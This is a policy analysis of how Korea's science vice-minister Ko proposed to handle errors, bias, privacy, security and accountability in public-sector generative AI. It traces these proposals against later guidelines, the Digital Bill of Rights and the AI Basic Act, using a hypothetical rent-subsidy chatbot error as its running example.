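The export control is better evidence for the case for independence than anything Ha could offer in 2023, when he had to argue from app-store fees. But it does not show that the Korean models are good enough to replace foreign ones if access ends.

In May 2026, a month before the export control, the Science Ministry joined an OpenAI programme that gives selected governments its latest models for defence against cyberattacks. The Korea Internet & Security Agency runs the Korean side, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT Teams Up with OpenAI on Security Response*. OpenAI could withdraw these models, unlike the copies of GPT-OSS on the officials' platform.

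Korea is also working on a replacement. Bae plans to introduce a Korean security model in the public sector before the end of 2026. Han (2026) reports in *Naver AI Is Defensive, LG Corp. AI Is Offensive* that Naver and LG are jointly building two large security models using 4,000 graphics processors.

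## How did he propose to handle errors, bias, security and accountability?

In October 2023, public bodies' main worries about generative AI were wrong answers, leaks of confidential files, and cost. Choosing a Korean model does not prevent wrong answers or leaks. The Asia Business Daily wrote that hallucination, in which a model presents a false statement as fact, could be a "fatal weakness" in public work, because people repeat official mistakes and then trust the government less.

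Ko acknowledged the risk of errors and leaks in his May 2023 interview. He listed accuracy, security and bias as issues the government would review and improve, and he proposed some kind of remedy for each.

### Would official documents make the answers correct?

Ko's remedy for both inaccuracy and bias, he told The Asia Business Daily, was the fine-tuning in the second phase of his plan.

Fine-tuning can teach a model a ministry's vocabulary and the usual form of its answers, but it cannot guarantee that an answer is right, even if every training document is accurate and up to date.

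Suppose a rent subsidy for people under 35 takes parents' income into account unless the applicant is married. The training data contains hundreds of notices and past replies that give the general rule, but only one circular that explains the exception. A 24-year-old woman asks whether she can get the subsidy, gives her parents' income, and mentions that she and her husband have just moved. The model replies that her parents earn too much. It has learned the answer that usually follows a question about parents' income, but that answer is wrong here because she is married.

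Software that finds the circular and passes it to the model would help, but the model would still have to account for the husband and apply the exception. To measure how often the model fails, the ministry would need to test it on several hundred questions, including unusual cases, and have experienced officials grade the answers.

Ko came closest to proposing such a test in September 2023, at a government communication forum in Sharjah. According to the Asia Business Daily, he said Korea planned to propose ways to "fairly evaluate the reliability of generative AI". He is not known to have set out a method or a pass mark. Korea now has an AI Safety Institute that assesses AI systems, but a model can pass a general safety assessment and still misapply one ministry's rent rules.

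His claim about bias was weaker. Internal documents record what officials did. If they used to be stricter with applicants from one region, a model trained on their letters may learn to discourage people from that region. Fine-tuning removes a bias only if someone has found it and chosen training data to correct it. Testers can look for bias by sending the model pairs of enquiries that differ only in a detail that should not matter, such as the applicant's home town, and comparing the replies.

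The rent enquiry involves a family's income, so NIA's advice on personal information would have ruled out using generative AI for it. The agency also wanted technical staff to develop AI services with the departments that run them. That is good advice for a rent chatbot, since the people who handle applications every day are most likely to remember the exception for married applicants.

### Who has seen the file?

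Ko called security and the protection of personal information "the most important prerequisites" of the whole programme. His proposals here were more specific and included the secured area for training. Korea has since applied a similar principle in official "data safe zones", where developers can use sensitive data without releasing it.

He also wanted people to be able to see records of who had used their personal data. If a district official looked up a neighbour's welfare file out of curiosity, the neighbour could find the entry and complain. In January 2023, Koh presented these records as a way to relieve public anxiety about leaks and abuse. The OECD's *Assessment and recommendations*, the opening chapter of its review of Korea, reports that only 43% of the population believe public agencies would use their personal data for legitimate purposes.

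His other main proposal was zero-trust security. An older kind of network checks users only when they enter, so a thief with one official's password may be able to move through many systems. A zero-trust network keeps checking each user's identity and permissions. The thief might still read the welfare files that the official handles, but could not reach the tax records.

The idea has lasted well. At a public-sector AI exhibition in 2026, a representative of the technology company LG CNS said that AI agents had made the older approach invalid and zero trust vital, according to Bizhankook's *Enemy of Public AI* (2026). LG CNS was promoting its own security products there, so it had a commercial interest in making that claim.

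However, a language model can leak information in a way that these measures may miss. A model trained on unpublished documents can memorise passages, and a user may be able to extract them with the right questions. Because the user never opens the original file, its permissions offer no protection and its access record shows nothing unusual.

The Personal Information Protection Commission, Korea's privacy regulator, addressed this risk in July 2024 in guidelines on training AI with publicly available personal data. According to the OECD's summary, the commission considered running an AI service riskier for the people whose data is used than training the model. It recommended removing duplicates from the training data, filtering the model's answers and having testers try to break its privacy protections. A ministry can also leave confidential documents out of the training data and let software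 retrieve them only for users allowed to read them.

In July 2026 the commission followed with privacy guidelines for AI in public bodies and presented them as practical help for agencies adopting the technology (PIPC, 2026).

Ko had also promised a joint public-private monitoring system for security incidents and system failures. A 2025 fire at a state data centre in Daejeon exposed the weakness of the government's infrastructure, and the government now plans disaster recovery for about 15,000 public systems by 2030, Bizhankook reports. Monitoring can detect such failures, but services need a second site to keep running through one.

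### A bill of rights, but not a binding one

Ko spoke in Sharjah on a panel called "Robot Ethics: Asimov's Predictions", according to the Sharjah Government Media Bureau. "Many risks of AI have already surfaced," he said, and argued that governments should take the lead in writing guidelines so that AI would benefit people. He added that countries were competing intensely to do this.

He also said that Korea would soon present its principles for the digital age. The Science Ministry published them twelve days later, on 25 September 2023, as the Digital Bill of Rights. The Asia Business Daily's *Government Announces 'Digital Bill of Rights'* describes a charter of six chapters and 28 articles on topics including platform work and the digital divide between countries.

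Several articles are relevant to a government chatbot. Article 8 provides for protection from unjust discrimination and bias caused by digital technology. Article 9 concerns people's ability to see, correct, delete and transfer their personal information. Article 18 calls for preventing and managing digital risks and giving the public clear information about them.

Article 10 is the most useful for the woman with the rent enquiry. It lets anyone demand a non-digital alternative in the public sector, so she could insist on asking an official. This goes further than Ko's proposals in May, when his interviewer asked about people who struggle with technology. He suggested a design guide, assistive devices for disabled people, helpers for the elderly and local training centres, which all help people use digital services but do not let them opt out.

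But the woman would have to suspect the chatbot was wrong before asking for an official. The charter contains no specific right to an explanation, an appeal or human review of an automated answer. The White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, published a year earlier, included explanations and human alternatives among its principles, as the Science Ministry notes in its commentary on the Korean charter.

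She also could not enforce the charter. Lee reports in *Gov't hopes 'Digital Bill of Rights' will set global standard* that it is legally non-binding, but that the vice minister responsible hoped it would guide lawmakers and companies much as the constitution guides the courts.

In March 2024, Ko took a similar position at the G7 meeting in Trento. When other participants called for action on AI's potential risks, he replied that Korea was carefully considering a balanced policy that would ensure safety without missing out on innovation, according to The Asia Business Daily. The charter has the same balance, with a chapter on safety followed by one on innovation that calls for "reasonable" regulation and respect for private autonomy.

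A ministry using a chatbot would have to choose between fewer mistakes and shorter waits. A chatbot that passes every doubtful question to an official will make fewer mistakes, but it will also do less to shorten the queue. Ko gave the meeting figures for shorter waits in the complaint pilot, but he is not known to have said how many wrong answers he would accept.

### The guidelines arrive

On 4 September 2023, nine days before he spoke in Sharjah, Ko promised that technical and operational guidelines for the "effective and proper use" of hyperscale AI in the public sector would come "soon", The Asia Business Daily reported. The government and NIA had been working since June on criteria for suitable uses, and the newspaper expected guidelines by the end of the year.

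They came out in April 2024, when agencies could begin applying for money to build the 100 AI services. The Interior Ministry had already published a guide in 2023 to help officials use ChatGPT safely, with sample prompts for tasks such as drafting, translation and writing code.

Ko kept his promise, a few months late. The guidelines' key principles included giving priority to private companies' cloud and AI services, according to Thian, so the guidelines were partly a way of encouraging agencies to adopt the technology. The Committee issued a second version in April 2025, after Ko had left. MLex's *South Korea issues updated guidelines on public-sector use of AI* (2025) reports that this version advised institutions to avoid "reckless introduction" of AI and to keep a strategic goal in mind, such as solving a social problem or improving a service.

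Ko had also said in May 2023 that the government would establish ethical principles with the ministries concerned. The Science Ministry had already released national AI ethics standards in 2020, and their ten requirements included accountability and transparency. In August 2026, ministries jointly issued a new set of AI ethics principles for everyone who develops or uses AI. The preamble mentions the danger of people depending too much on AI, which Ko's remedies did not cover. For example, an official who has approved many good drafts may read the next one less carefully.

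### Who answers for a wrong reply?

If the woman believes the chatbot and loses a year's subsidy because she did not apply, an access record might show that the system checked her family register that morning. The record would not explain why the reply did not account for her marriage, or settle who should compensate her. The ministry chose the chatbot, a company supplied the model, and perhaps no official ever saw her question.

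Ko is not known to have spoken publicly about legal responsibility for a mistake like this, a citizen's right to appeal or compulsory human review. He described the AI as an aid to officials, which implies that a person would remain in charge of the office work. But he also wanted to use it in services for citizens, and he gave no rule for when an official would have to check its answers there.

The lack of an appeal could matter as much as the lack of a review. The woman can challenge an official's formal rejection of her application, but she may have no decision to challenge if a chatbot puts her off applying.

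A fuller record would at least help to establish what went wrong. An industry insider at the 2026 exhibition told Bizhankook that public institutions must be able to trace each question, the model that answered it and the data that model used. An investigator could then check whether the model had received the circular about married applicants. Ko's records covered only access to personal data. None of the 13 public institutions in the OECD's survey reported using data to support accountability through audit trails, although some may keep such records for other purposes.

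The law now goes much further than Ko's proposals. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect in January 2026. It places extra duties on operators of "high-impact" AI, a category that includes systems in healthcare, transport and public services. Under the government's guideline on those duties, operators must have plans to manage risks and protect users, assign people to supervise the system, and keep records of what they have done. They must also be ready to explain a result, the main criteria behind it and the general nature of the training data, as far as technically possible.

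An explanation could have saved the woman's subsidy. If the chatbot had told her that it had counted her parents' income, she might have pointed out that she was married. However, the strictest duties may not apply to her case. A system that decides who receives a subsidy is an obvious candidate for the high-impact category, but an operator could argue that a chatbot only provides information. Even where the duties do apply, an explanation does not guarantee a new decision or compensation.

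The OECD, which completed its assessment before the Act took effect, thought public institutions would need practical tools, training and oversight to comply. It also recommended clarifying accountability among the many bodies involved in government AI and assessing each AI project before, during and after its introduction. An assessment during use could catch the rent chatbot's mistake even if the woman never complained.

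It also recommended a compulsory public register of the AI systems that government uses. Much of the information may already exist, because in 2025 the National Intelligence Service began surveying AI projects across central ministries, metropolitan governments and public institutions to help update its security guidelines. A public register would let outsiders see some of it. The Dutch government's register, though voluntary, has entries for whether an algorithm advises or decides, what human oversight it has, and which authority is responsible for it, with contact details for questions.
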